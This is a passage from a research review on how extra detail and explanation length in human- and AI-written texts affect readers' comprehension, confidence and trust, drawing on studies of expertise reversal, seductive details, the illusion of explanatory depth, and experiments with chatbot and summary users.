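Cognitive load theory offers an explanation for the reversal. The text helps a beginner fit the parts of the circuit together, but an experienced apprentice already recognizes the circuit as one unit, so checking the text against it adds nothing.

The effect is probably smaller for most chat answers. The explanations in the diagrams were hard to ignore because they sat beside the parts that apprentices had to look at. A chemist who asks about ice can skip a one-sentence definition of density. Skipping is harder when an assistant mixes the basics into a long reply, because an expert then has to read everything to find what is new.

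Danielle McNamara and colleagues found a similar reversal in plain text in 1996, but they explained it differently. They gave schoolchildren versions of a text on heart disease that varied in coherence, or how fully they spelled out the connections between ideas. To increase coherence, they replaced pronouns with nouns, added linking words and supplied background that connected one statement to the next. Children who knew little about the heart learned more from the fuller versions. Those who knew more did better with the sparse version on questions that required inference or problem solving, but it did not give them the same advantage in recalling the text.

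McNamara and colleagues argued that gaps in the text improved knowledgeable readers' understanding by making them work out the missing connections. Readers without the knowledge to fill the gaps failed to understand the text.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If redundancy is the problem, a writer should remove what the reader already knows and keep every new connection explicit. If gaps are useful in themselves, a writer might leave out connections the reader could work out. The second approach is risky in an assistant's answer, since the user may need the information at once and may infer the wrong connection. It also seems to suit fewer people than the 1996 result suggested. O'Reilly and McNamara (2007) found that only knowledgeable readers with weaker reading skills benefited from text with gaps. Skilled readers who knew the subject learned more from the coherent version,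 probably because they were already thinking actively about the text.

*Learning from History Text* (Voss and Silfies, 1996) found that reading skill also mattered. How much people learned depended on their prior knowledge when a text left out the causes of events, but on their reading skill when an expanded version stated them. The added explanations seem to have replaced the missing knowledge, but readers still had to follow a longer text. A fuller answer may therefore help least when someone is both new to the subject and a weak reader.

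### Machine-written text for different readers

The studies above used texts written by people. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) asked whether readers' backgrounds matter in the same way for machine-written summaries of scientific papers. They prepared ten papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum at three levels: sentences from the paper itself, a version for college-educated adults and a plainer version. A science writer wrote the two simpler versions for the first of their three studies, and language models wrote them for the other two. Each study had about 200 participants.

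In the first study, people who had never heard of a topic rated the plainest summary 1.5 points easier to read than the original sentences, on a five-point scale. They were also 1.2 points more confident that they had understood it. People who knew the topic well gave all three versions similar ratings. This last result is uncertain, because only 26 of the 597 ratings came from people who said they knew the topic well, and none came from people who had published on it.

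The plainest summaries were also shorter, and they contained only 48% of the information in the original sentences. In the third study, August and colleagues tried to simplify the text without losing information by having GPT-3.5 rewrite one sentence at a time and explain difficult details instead of dropping them. The rewritten summaries kept 98% of the information but averaged about 1,000 words, compared with 359 for the science writer's plain version.

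With these longer summaries, most of the benefit disappeared. Newcomers found them only 0.4 points easier than the original sentences and were 0.4 points more confident, while other readers' ratings showed no reliable difference. This compares two studies with different readers and writers, so length may not be the only cause. Still, an assistant that explains every detail in simple words may lose much of a simple answer's appeal. The ratings measure perceived understanding, and nobody took a comprehension test. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones might explain the same details in fewer words.

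The study also bears on people who read to make a decision, who may need a limitation or an exception more than anything else in the answer because it could change what they do. The summaries had five sections that readers could open or ignore. In the first study, people who knew a topic well skipped on average 0.7 more sections of the plainest version than of the original. The third study did not repeat this pattern. Instead, people with moderate knowledge skipped more sections of the middle version.

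Across all three studies, people skipped the section on the paper's limitations most often. August and colleagues treat this as a serious risk. However, limitations made up 25% of the skipped sections, only slightly more than the 20% expected if people had skipped all five sections equally. A sensible precaution would be to put a limitation that could change a decision next to the claim it qualifies, where readers are less likely to miss it.

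### Conditions for useful detail

The table combines these findings. Its evidence ratings are rough and show how well the research supports each effect in general. Hardly any of that research used answers from AI assistants.

| Reader's knowledge | Purpose | Type of detail | Expected effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Learn | Definitions, causes and links between steps | Better comprehension, if the reader can follow a longer text | Moderate |
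| Low or mixed | Learn in a fixed time | Many examples and illustrations | Worse memory for main points in some experiments, better in others | Moderate but conflicting |
| Low or mixed | Learn at own pace | Many examples and illustrations | Similar memory for main points, in about twice the time | Moderate, mostly from one passage |
| Low | Act now | An example of the exact step, or help with a likely error | Faster and more successful work | Moderate, from old computer manuals |
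| Low | Act now | Underlying concepts | Little benefit when the task is clear | Limited |
| High | Learn | Explanations of what the reader knows | No benefit, and sometimes less learning | Moderate, but varies with reading skill |
| Any | Decide | Limitations, risks and exceptions | Probably useful, but easy to overlook | Weak, with no test of actual decisions |

Unlike seductive details, relevant detail often has a benefit to weigh against its harm. The same sentence can also belong in different rows for different readers, as the one on burst pipes does for someone who is curious and someone who needs to protect their pipes. An evaluation that counted every elaboration as padding would penalize some of the most useful sentences an assistant writes.

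### Letting the reader choose

An assistant rarely knows which row applies, because a short question reveals little about the user's knowledge or purpose. One solution is to let users adjust the answer themselves.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tried this with 16 people, most of whom came from universities and had a background in science or engineering. Each person explored two scientific topics they knew little about, one with an ordinary chat interface and one with a slider that offered every answer at five levels of complexity. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in both.

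Thirteen of the 16 liked the flexibility. Thirteen also found the ordinary chat inconsistent, with too much or too little information or jargon. Seven ended up typing instructions about the level they wanted. When moving the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter answer. Many people therefore seem to notice when an answer does not suit them, at least if the problem is an unfamiliar word or too many facts.

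The slider did not always work well, and ten people said its levels should differ more from each other. Panigrahi and August therefore tested several models from 2025 on 98 scientific questions written by experts. Each model wrote five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The researchers measured the share of unfamiliar words, the number of separate facts and the length of each version. All three should have risen at each of the four steps from the simplest version to the most advanced.

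The models controlled length far more easily than jargon or the number of facts. GPT-5.1 increased length at every step for 98% of the questions, but it did so for the number of facts for only 32% and for jargon for only 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best on jargon, increasing it at every step for 46% of the questions, and it increased all three measures at every step for 17%. Versions in random order would rise at every step less than 1% of the time, so the models had some control. They did better when the levels ran from a child to an expert, where the best result on all three measures was 34%.

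Moving such a slider up therefore reliably lengthens the answer but doesn't always make it more informative. In some cases, the longer version contained fewer facts and less jargon than the version one level down, because the model had used the extra words to explain a technical term. A newcomer might welcome that explanation, but it appeared in the version for more advanced readers.

Panigrahi and August did not test whether people learned more with the slider. Their participants were also used to reading scientific material and may have been better than most people at judging how much they could follow. Even a perfect slider would improve understanding only if readers could tell which version they understood best.

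## How detail affects confidence and the feeling of understanding

The argument's second premise is that readers do not reliably notice when extra detail harms their understanding. In Panigrahi and August's slider experiment, most participants wanted less jargon or less information when an answer did not suit them, which seems to count against this premise. But readers know that something is wrong when they meet an unfamiliar word, whereas an aside about the *Titanic* is easy to follow, so they would notice its harm only if they felt that they understood less. Several lines of research suggest that readers' feeling of understanding often does not match their actual understanding.

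### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zippers and can openers. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Across several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

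Other researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in children and in experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. General overconfidence does not seem to fully explain the illusion, since Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

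One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use something for knowing how it works. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" but want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A reader of the answer about ice could make the same mistake and feel that "ice is less dense" settles the matter without being able to say why it is less dense.

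In these experiments, people discovered the gap when they had to explain something themselves. People who read an assistant's explanation seldom have to do that, so they may go on feeling that they understand without testing whether they do. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a thing to them, because they mistake a grasp of what they can observe for a grasp of the underlying mechanism. But a short explanation could have this effect as easily as a long one. Because of the illusion, readers could plausibly fail to notice a loss of understanding, but researchers need other experiments to find out whether added detail makes the problem worse.

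### Irrelevant science in explanations

Weisberg and colleagues ran such experiments in 2008. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good or bad explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some people saw either explanation with an extra sentence attributing the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe that brain scans had linked to self-knowledge. The sentence did not help to explain why people overestimate.

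*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the original study, in which three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the sentence was added.

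Comparing explanations side by side only partly protected people from being misled. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later study in which Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a bad explanation together. People usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical vocabulary.

For some years it was unclear whether the finding would replicate. In 2014, Scurich and Shniderman wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to do so had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with their prior beliefs and criticized the same study when it did not. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the related claim that brain images are unusually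 persuasive, which Weisberg and colleagues had not tested. A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with about 13,800 people and, according to Väth and colleagues, found a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience on laypeople's ratings.

In Väth and colleagues' own results, the effect depended heavily on the reader and the material. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the explanation for the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the sentence of neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28. The researchers then ran an online study in which 430 people rated explanations of 18 findings, and the neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, whether the explanation was good or bad. It may be more worrying that quality mattered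 so little. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave two or three points to a bad explanation that explained nothing.

Several experiments have shown that the added length does not account for the appeal of neuroscience in explanations. But other preferences could lead people to favor a padded answer. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that also gave the phenomenon an uninformative label.

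Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo studied scientific jargon more generally in 2025 and found that it could make an explanation harder for laypeople to understand yet more satisfying, because people assumed that the technical terms filled a gap in the explanation. People were less impressed by poor explanations with jargon when they had first tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. People can know that they haven't fully understood an explanation and still think it is a good one, which helps to reconcile the neuroscience results with those of August and colleagues, whose newcomers felt more confident that they had understood a plain summary than a technical one.

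A high rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that readers believe they understood. The neuroscience experiments also didn't test what people learned, so they can't show that the irrelevant sentence reduced comprehension. They do show that many readers don't rate an explanation lower when it includes irrelevant material, which matters because developers use judgments like these as training data.

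### Longer answers and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of an AI's explanation affects people's trust in its answer. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with an AI's answer and usually an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school to professional level, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

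Of the 301 people, 122 saw the explanations that the models gave by default. The other 179 saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. The model stated that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer. It then gave a long explanation, a short one or none at all. The median lengths, in words, were:

| Model | Long explanation | Short explanation | Statement of certainty only |
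|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with only a statement of certainty, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it did not. This is strong evidence that the increase was real, but a Bayes factor does not measure how large an increase is.

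Higher confidence would be justified if the longer explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer from the model than in a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if a reader gives two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%, the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 on average, and one who rates every right answer above every wrong one scores 1. Adding five points to every rating would leave the AUC unchanged, so confidence can rise without any improvement in judgment.

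Hundred-word explanations made people more confident than a nine-word statement of certainty alone, but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the statement alone. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

Both figures are low partly because of the design. The researchers gave each question all three levels of certainty about equally often, so "I am sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones, and it misled anyone who trusted it. But people who saw the default explanations did only slightly better, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were more informative, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but the explanations did not convey this information to readers.

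Knowing the subject did not seem to help people judge GPT-3.5's answers. Those who rated their own expertise above 50% were not significantly better at it than those who rated it lower. On the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an answer themselves, they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

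Statements of certainty that matched the model's internal probability worked better than longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant that expresses doubt when its internal probability is low, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match that probability. Compared with the default explanations, people's confidence in this subset was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

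The experiment is limited as evidence about understanding because it measured trust in an answer. Someone can rightly trust that ice floats because it is less dense than water without understanding why lower density makes it float. The long explanations were separate texts rather than padded versions of the short ones, so they may have differed in more than length. All three models are old, and newer ones would get far fewer of these questions wrong. That makes misplaced trust less common, but there is no obvious reason people would have stopped taking length as a sign of quality.

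### Confidence in predicting an AI

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth used a test closer to transfer. They showed 28 people a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. If the first question was "Do all birds fly?", the related one might be "Do some birds fly?" People predicted first without seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, and then again after seeing it.

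Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when people saw the explanations, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance. People always saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

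Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. But a plausible detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous.

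Hong and Roth also gave the task to AI models, and explanations helped the models far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, averaged over a larger set of explanations than people saw. A developer who tests explanations on models instead of people could therefore greatly overestimate how useful they are to readers.

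*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested only AI models, so its results may not apply to people either. The models judged how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be. Their accuracy was 45% without a written explanation, 48% with one and 46% with an explanation of a different forecast, and these differences were not significant. Their average confidence rose slightly, from 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation to 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. If people reacted the same way, having an explanation would reassure them whatever it contained.

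### False trust and familiarity

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether an AI model's answers were right on problems that most of the participants could not solve. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each of five conditions. Each person saw eight math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which the model, DeepSeek R1, had solved correctly. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

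One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers calculated false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If someone accepts five answers and two are wrong, their false trust is 40%.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and overall accuracy was higher with every type of explanation than without one. The one-sided argument made people accept more answers in general. They accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 54% with no explanation. Only people who saw arguments for and against accepted clearly fewer wrong answers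 (47%), and they still accepted more of the right ones (68%). With about 200 judgments in each condition, several of these differences could be due to chance.

The results also varied with how familiar people said they were with a problem. The table gives the accuracy of their judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| Familiarity | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
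|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80% (29%) | 64% (33%) | 79% (21%) | 77% (33%) | 62% (29%) |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% (51%) | 62% (41%) | 52% (45%) | 61% (37%) | 64% (36%) |
| Could not solve it | 47% (54%) | 59% (44%) | 57% (48%) | 51% (54%) | 57% (46%) |

People who could not solve a problem immediately judged more accurately with every type of explanation than with the answer alone. Those who already knew the answer did no better with an explanation, and did worse with some types. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but some of the groups were probably very small. The 62% in the top row, for example, could be 8 correct judgments out of 13.

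People judged the model's answers less accurately when they found its full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged correctly 56% of the time. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged correctly 67% of the time. They were most likely to call an explanation helpful when it argued only that the answer was right.

### When explanations improve judgment

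*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered obscure yes/no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a reply from an AI. Some replies gave only an answer, and others added a paragraph of explanation. In one part of the experiment, explanations clearly improved both accuracy and confidence.

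When the AI was right, the explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% and their confidence from 4.55 to 5.26 on a seven-point scale. When the AI was wrong, the explanation also raised their confidence, from 4.92 to 5.47, but lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. In both cases, the explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI.

Whether explanations help overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, the AI was right half the time, so the explanations raised average accuracy by only about three percentage points. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from about 63% to 72%. Today's assistants are more reliable than the one in the experiment, so a persuasive explanation will usually persuade people of a correct answer, even if it doesn't make them better at recognizing errors.

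People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. The one on South America, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of the population lived in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When there was no explanation, adding links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Unlike a longer argument for the answer, these details gave people a reason to doubt it, as did the arguments for and against in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

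These studies also did not directly test whether readers miss the harm done by extra detail. Kim and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none, but users often need an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues came closer by comparing long explanations with short ones, but neither team tested how well people understood the content. A direct test would give readers either a plain or a padded explanation and compare how much they thought they understood with how much they actually did. Some studies of medical summaries make this comparison possible by collecting both ratings and test scores. Until researchers do the same for extraneous detail, the evidence that readers miss its harm remains indirect, though there is reasonably strong evidence that they favor longer explanations and ones that include irrelevant science.

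Misplaced confidence may also stop people from finding out more. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a correct answer without an explanation or sources wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time, compared with 28% with an explanation. Much of this drop is probably good, since a bare answer leaves people wondering why it's correct. But when the answer was wrong, an explanation reduced the rate almost as much, from 65% to 28%.

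## What readers understand from AI-written explanations

The argument's third premise is that extra detail does the same harm in AI-written answers as in lessons. This would not be surprising, since a reader has the same limited working memory whoever wrote the text. But a single reply may contain both useless and helpful detail, so the combined effect could be to help or harm the reader's understanding.

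To test directly whether extra detail harms understanding, researchers need two versions of an AI-written answer that share the same core content, with extra detail in only one. Most researchers who have tested what people learn from AI-written text had other aims, such as comparing AI with human writers. How much we can learn about extra detail from their results depends on what else differed between the texts.

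### Summaries of medical research

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written summaries help people without medical training understand research. The researchers randomly chose 50 scientific abstracts with human-written plain-language summaries, and GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract. Four of its prompts each emphasized one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), one asked for all four, and one mentioned none. Each AI summary could be at most 350 tokens (roughly 260 words), the length of the longest human summary.

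The researchers recruited 150 readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Readers answered three multiple-choice questions about a study's purpose, methods and results while looking at a summary of it. They also rated how simple and coherent the summary was. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary next to the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful the summary was, and whether it added the background they needed.

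GPT-4's summaries were longer than the human ones but scored as easier to read on three standard readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length. Readers rated the two kinds about equally. None of the six types of AI summary received a significantly higher rating than the human summaries on any quality, and only one rating was significantly lower. The prompts seem to have made little difference, since the summaries meant to be simplest received the lowest ratings for simplicity.

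Readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. They recalled about as much from both, although the paper's discussion describes recall as worse for the AI summaries too. Consistent with the argument, people understood the longer AI summaries less well but did not rate them lower.

However, all five ratings did predict comprehension in a stricter set of 459 responses, from which Guo and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or were unusually fast or slow. Readers whose rating for background was one standard deviation higher answered about 4.5 percentage points more of the questions correctly. The difference was 4.8 points for faithfulness and 3.7 for simplicity. The ratings gave some indication of who had understood a summary, but they did not show that the human summaries worked better overall.

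The result for background suggests that adding the right material helps, which fits the earlier evidence on definitions and causal links for newcomers. Guo and colleagues take this result to show that background improves comprehension, but they did not vary the amount of background, and readers rated the background after answering the questions. Readers who had understood a summary may have been more inclined to say that it contained what they needed.

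### Automatic measures of comprehension

Developers often evaluate summaries with automatic metrics because testing people is slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues checked whether ten of these metrics predicted readers' comprehension. In the stricter set of responses, only QAEval did. It generates questions and answers from a reference text, then tests whether an AI model can find the right answers in the summary. A QAEval score one standard deviation higher was associated with 3.9 percentage points more correct answers from readers.

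Several of the other metrics count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Researchers designed two others, SARI and LENS, for simplified text. In the full set of 1,346 responses, five of the ten metrics predicted comprehension, but SARI and LENS still did not. QAEval again had the strongest relationship with comprehension.

QAEval probably works better because it checks whether the summary contains the information readers need. For the same reason, it might miss the harm from extra detail. An AI model can often find an answer in a padded text, so a concise summary and a padded one could get the same score even if people found the padded one harder to follow.

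### Why length may not be the cause

The length of GPT-4's summaries may not explain the lower comprehension, because the texts differed in many other ways. GPT-4 saw only the abstract, while the human writers presumably knew the whole study and could choose what mattered most. The summaries also differed in wording and in the order of information. GPT-4's additional text may have included more of the study's findings, so it was not necessarily extraneous. Guo and colleagues say that the reason for the human summaries' advantage is unclear.

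The questions could also have favored the human summaries. Another AI model, LLaMA-3, wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them, but the paper does not specify which text LLaMA-3 worked from. If it used the human summaries, the answers would be easier to find there.

A much larger experiment at Google found that wording alone can change how much people understand. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Gemini to simplify 31 excerpts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance while keeping as much of the information as possible. Among 4,563 participants, those who read a simplified text answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, so wording could easily account for a difference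 between two medical summaries.

Readers of the simplified texts in this experiment were also more confident in their answers (by 0.24 points on a five-point scale) and found the task easier (by 0.33 points), which matched their results. They seem to have noticed that simpler wording helped them, though they might still not notice when an easy-to-read aside harms their understanding.

Guidroz and colleagues, who were not studying length, used shorter texts in their main experiment because people in a pilot may have searched the long texts for answers instead of trying to understand them. The improvement from simpler wording did not depend on whether people could look back at the text. This gives some reason to think that results from closed-book tests can apply to people who have an answer on the screen.

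### Personalized summaries

In a more recent study, the AI-written summaries were shorter than the human ones, and people understood them better. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read three summaries by experts from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. For three other Cochrane reviews, the same people asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about each abstract. The AI then wrote a summary based on their questions.

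People averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension after reading the personalized summaries and 9.03 after reading the expert ones (95% CI for the difference, 0.21 to 1.39). The personalized summaries averaged 285 words, and the expert ones averaged 398.

Together with Guo and colleagues' results, this might suggest that shorter text works better, whoever writes it, although people in the personalized condition may well have read more text in total because they had already discussed the abstract with the chatbot. They always received the personalized summaries last, after practicing on the expert ones. Chan and colleagues found little sign of gradual improvement within each condition but could not rule out effects of practice or fatigue. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of personalization from those of interaction, length and writing style.

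People rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities, especially on how well they explained unfamiliar concepts. But people who gave higher ratings did not score noticeably higher on comprehension (no correlation exceeded 0.08 in either direction). Guo and colleagues found that ratings did predict comprehension, but only weakly, and 50 people are too few to detect such a weak relationship reliably.

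### When background misleads

Thirteen people did worse with the personalized summaries than with the expert ones. To find out why, Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the five whose scores fell by more than one point. One person had asked about a review of programs to improve children's diet and physical activity in childcare. The chatbot described what such programs often include. The review had found little or no effect on diet or activity, but the person then chose answers that meant the opposite.

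Another person asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressants. This person's score fell by three points, and they made mistakes on questions about treatment outcomes and side effects. A third asked about two cough medicines, and the chatbot emphasized that they were recommended for children over two. When the test asked which children faced safety concerns, this person chose those over two, but the correct answer was those under two.

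In each case, relevant background may have drawn attention away from the main finding. This resembles Harp and Mayer's diversion explanation, in which details lead readers to organize a text around the wrong idea. The person who asked for definitions got them, which suggests that users can cause the problem themselves. But these explanations were formed after the fact and cover only five people. Those five had averaged 11 out of 12 on the expert summaries, and scores that high tend to fall on a second test anyway.

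Added background can also be wrong. In a separate test without human readers, Chan and colleagues had five AI models write summaries for the participants and split each summary into individual claims. They checked claims that restated the abstract against the abstract itself, and claims that added an explanation against excerpts from the medical research database PubMed. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, with and without survey information about the reader.

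| Measure (from 0 to 1) | Not personalized | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims that restated the abstract | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Support for claims that added an explanation | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the reader's questions | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Personalized summaries answered more of what readers wanted to know, but the added explanations had less support. These scores probably exaggerate the errors, because the judge (also GPT-5.2) had only five excerpts to check each explanation against, and a true statement could score badly if it wasn't in any of them. Even so, newcomers may most need the material that an assistant is least able to take from its source.

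The researchers also looked for summaries that reinforced biases about protected groups. They found none from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but one small model did so in 6.5% of its summaries when given the reader's profile as a first-person story. The 6.5% figure is very uncertain because the automatic judge's ratings matched those of most human reviewers on only 60% of the summaries they checked for bias.

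### Learning through conversation

People can also learn by discussing a topic with an assistant, where what they say matters too. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analyzed 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about political issues such as crime and unemployment. The chatbot wrote about seven times as many words as the people did. Participants answered the same questions about their knowledge and confidence before and after each conversation.

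People became more confident when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's text (z = 4.58, where values beyond about 2 in either direction are statistically significant). But the overall relationship between explanation and knowledge was slightly negative and not significant (z = −1.64).

Furniturewala and colleagues also tested whether explanation was related to knowledge indirectly, through people's engagement. They estimated engagement by counting words in people's messages that suggest reasoning or uncertainty. The indirect relationship was significant but negative (z = −2.25). Taken at face value, this means that more explanation went with smaller gains in knowledge through engagement, yet they conclude that richer explanations support learning by engaging users.

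Longer conversations were associated with larger gains only among people whose messages showed more reflection or who felt able to understand politics. Length was measured in turns, so this result does not show whether longer replies help. The researchers also did not control how much the chatbot explained, so cause and effect could run in either direction. For example, people who were struggling may have prompted it to explain more.

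In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research a debated topic, such as school uniforms, with either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Afterwards, chatbot users listed an average of 2.77 arguments they had not mentioned before, compared with 2.58 for search users, but the difference was not significant. The quality of their reasoning and their sense of how much they had learned were also about the same.

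Chatbot users took longer, though, averaging 479 seconds compared with 329. The researchers suggest this may be because people had to read long replies. If so, the replies added time without reducing learning, much like the elaborations in the self-paced reading experiments at Kent State. Another possibility is that people found the chatbot more engaging.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen also describe much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in total. People who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who learned from web searches. An assistant might therefore impair learning by leaving readers too little to work out for themselves, and cutting detail would not fix that.

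Asking people to do more of the work can also harm their learning. Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, taught engineering and computer science students how wind turbines work. One group read an 18-page document, another talked to an AI, and a third completed a short self-explanation task before talking to the AI. The researchers had expected self-explanation to help, but the third group did worse on transfer than both other groups, especially students who knew little about the subject. The document and the conversations differed in content and form, so the experiment cannot show whether either contained too much detail.

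### Study guides and repetition

The experiment that came closest to adding AI-written material to a fixed text tested study guides. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), 273 undergraduates read six passages of about 900 words for five minutes each, then had another five minutes per passage. One group reread the passage, a second saw it next to an outline by ChatGPT, and a third saw it next to a version of the outline with 20 blanks to fill in.

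The outlines repeated information from the passage, so they were redundant in the sense used here. They didn't measurably help or harm learning. On questions that required students to connect several ideas, the data were about eight times as likely if the plain outline and rereading worked equally well as if one worked better. Students with the plain outline also did about as well as rereaders on details that the outline left out, so the outline doesn't seem to have distracted them from the rest of the passage.

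This is evidence that a summary next to a text may do little harm. But Klopukh compared the summary with rereading, which is also repetition. An organized outline is also more helpful than much of what assistants add.

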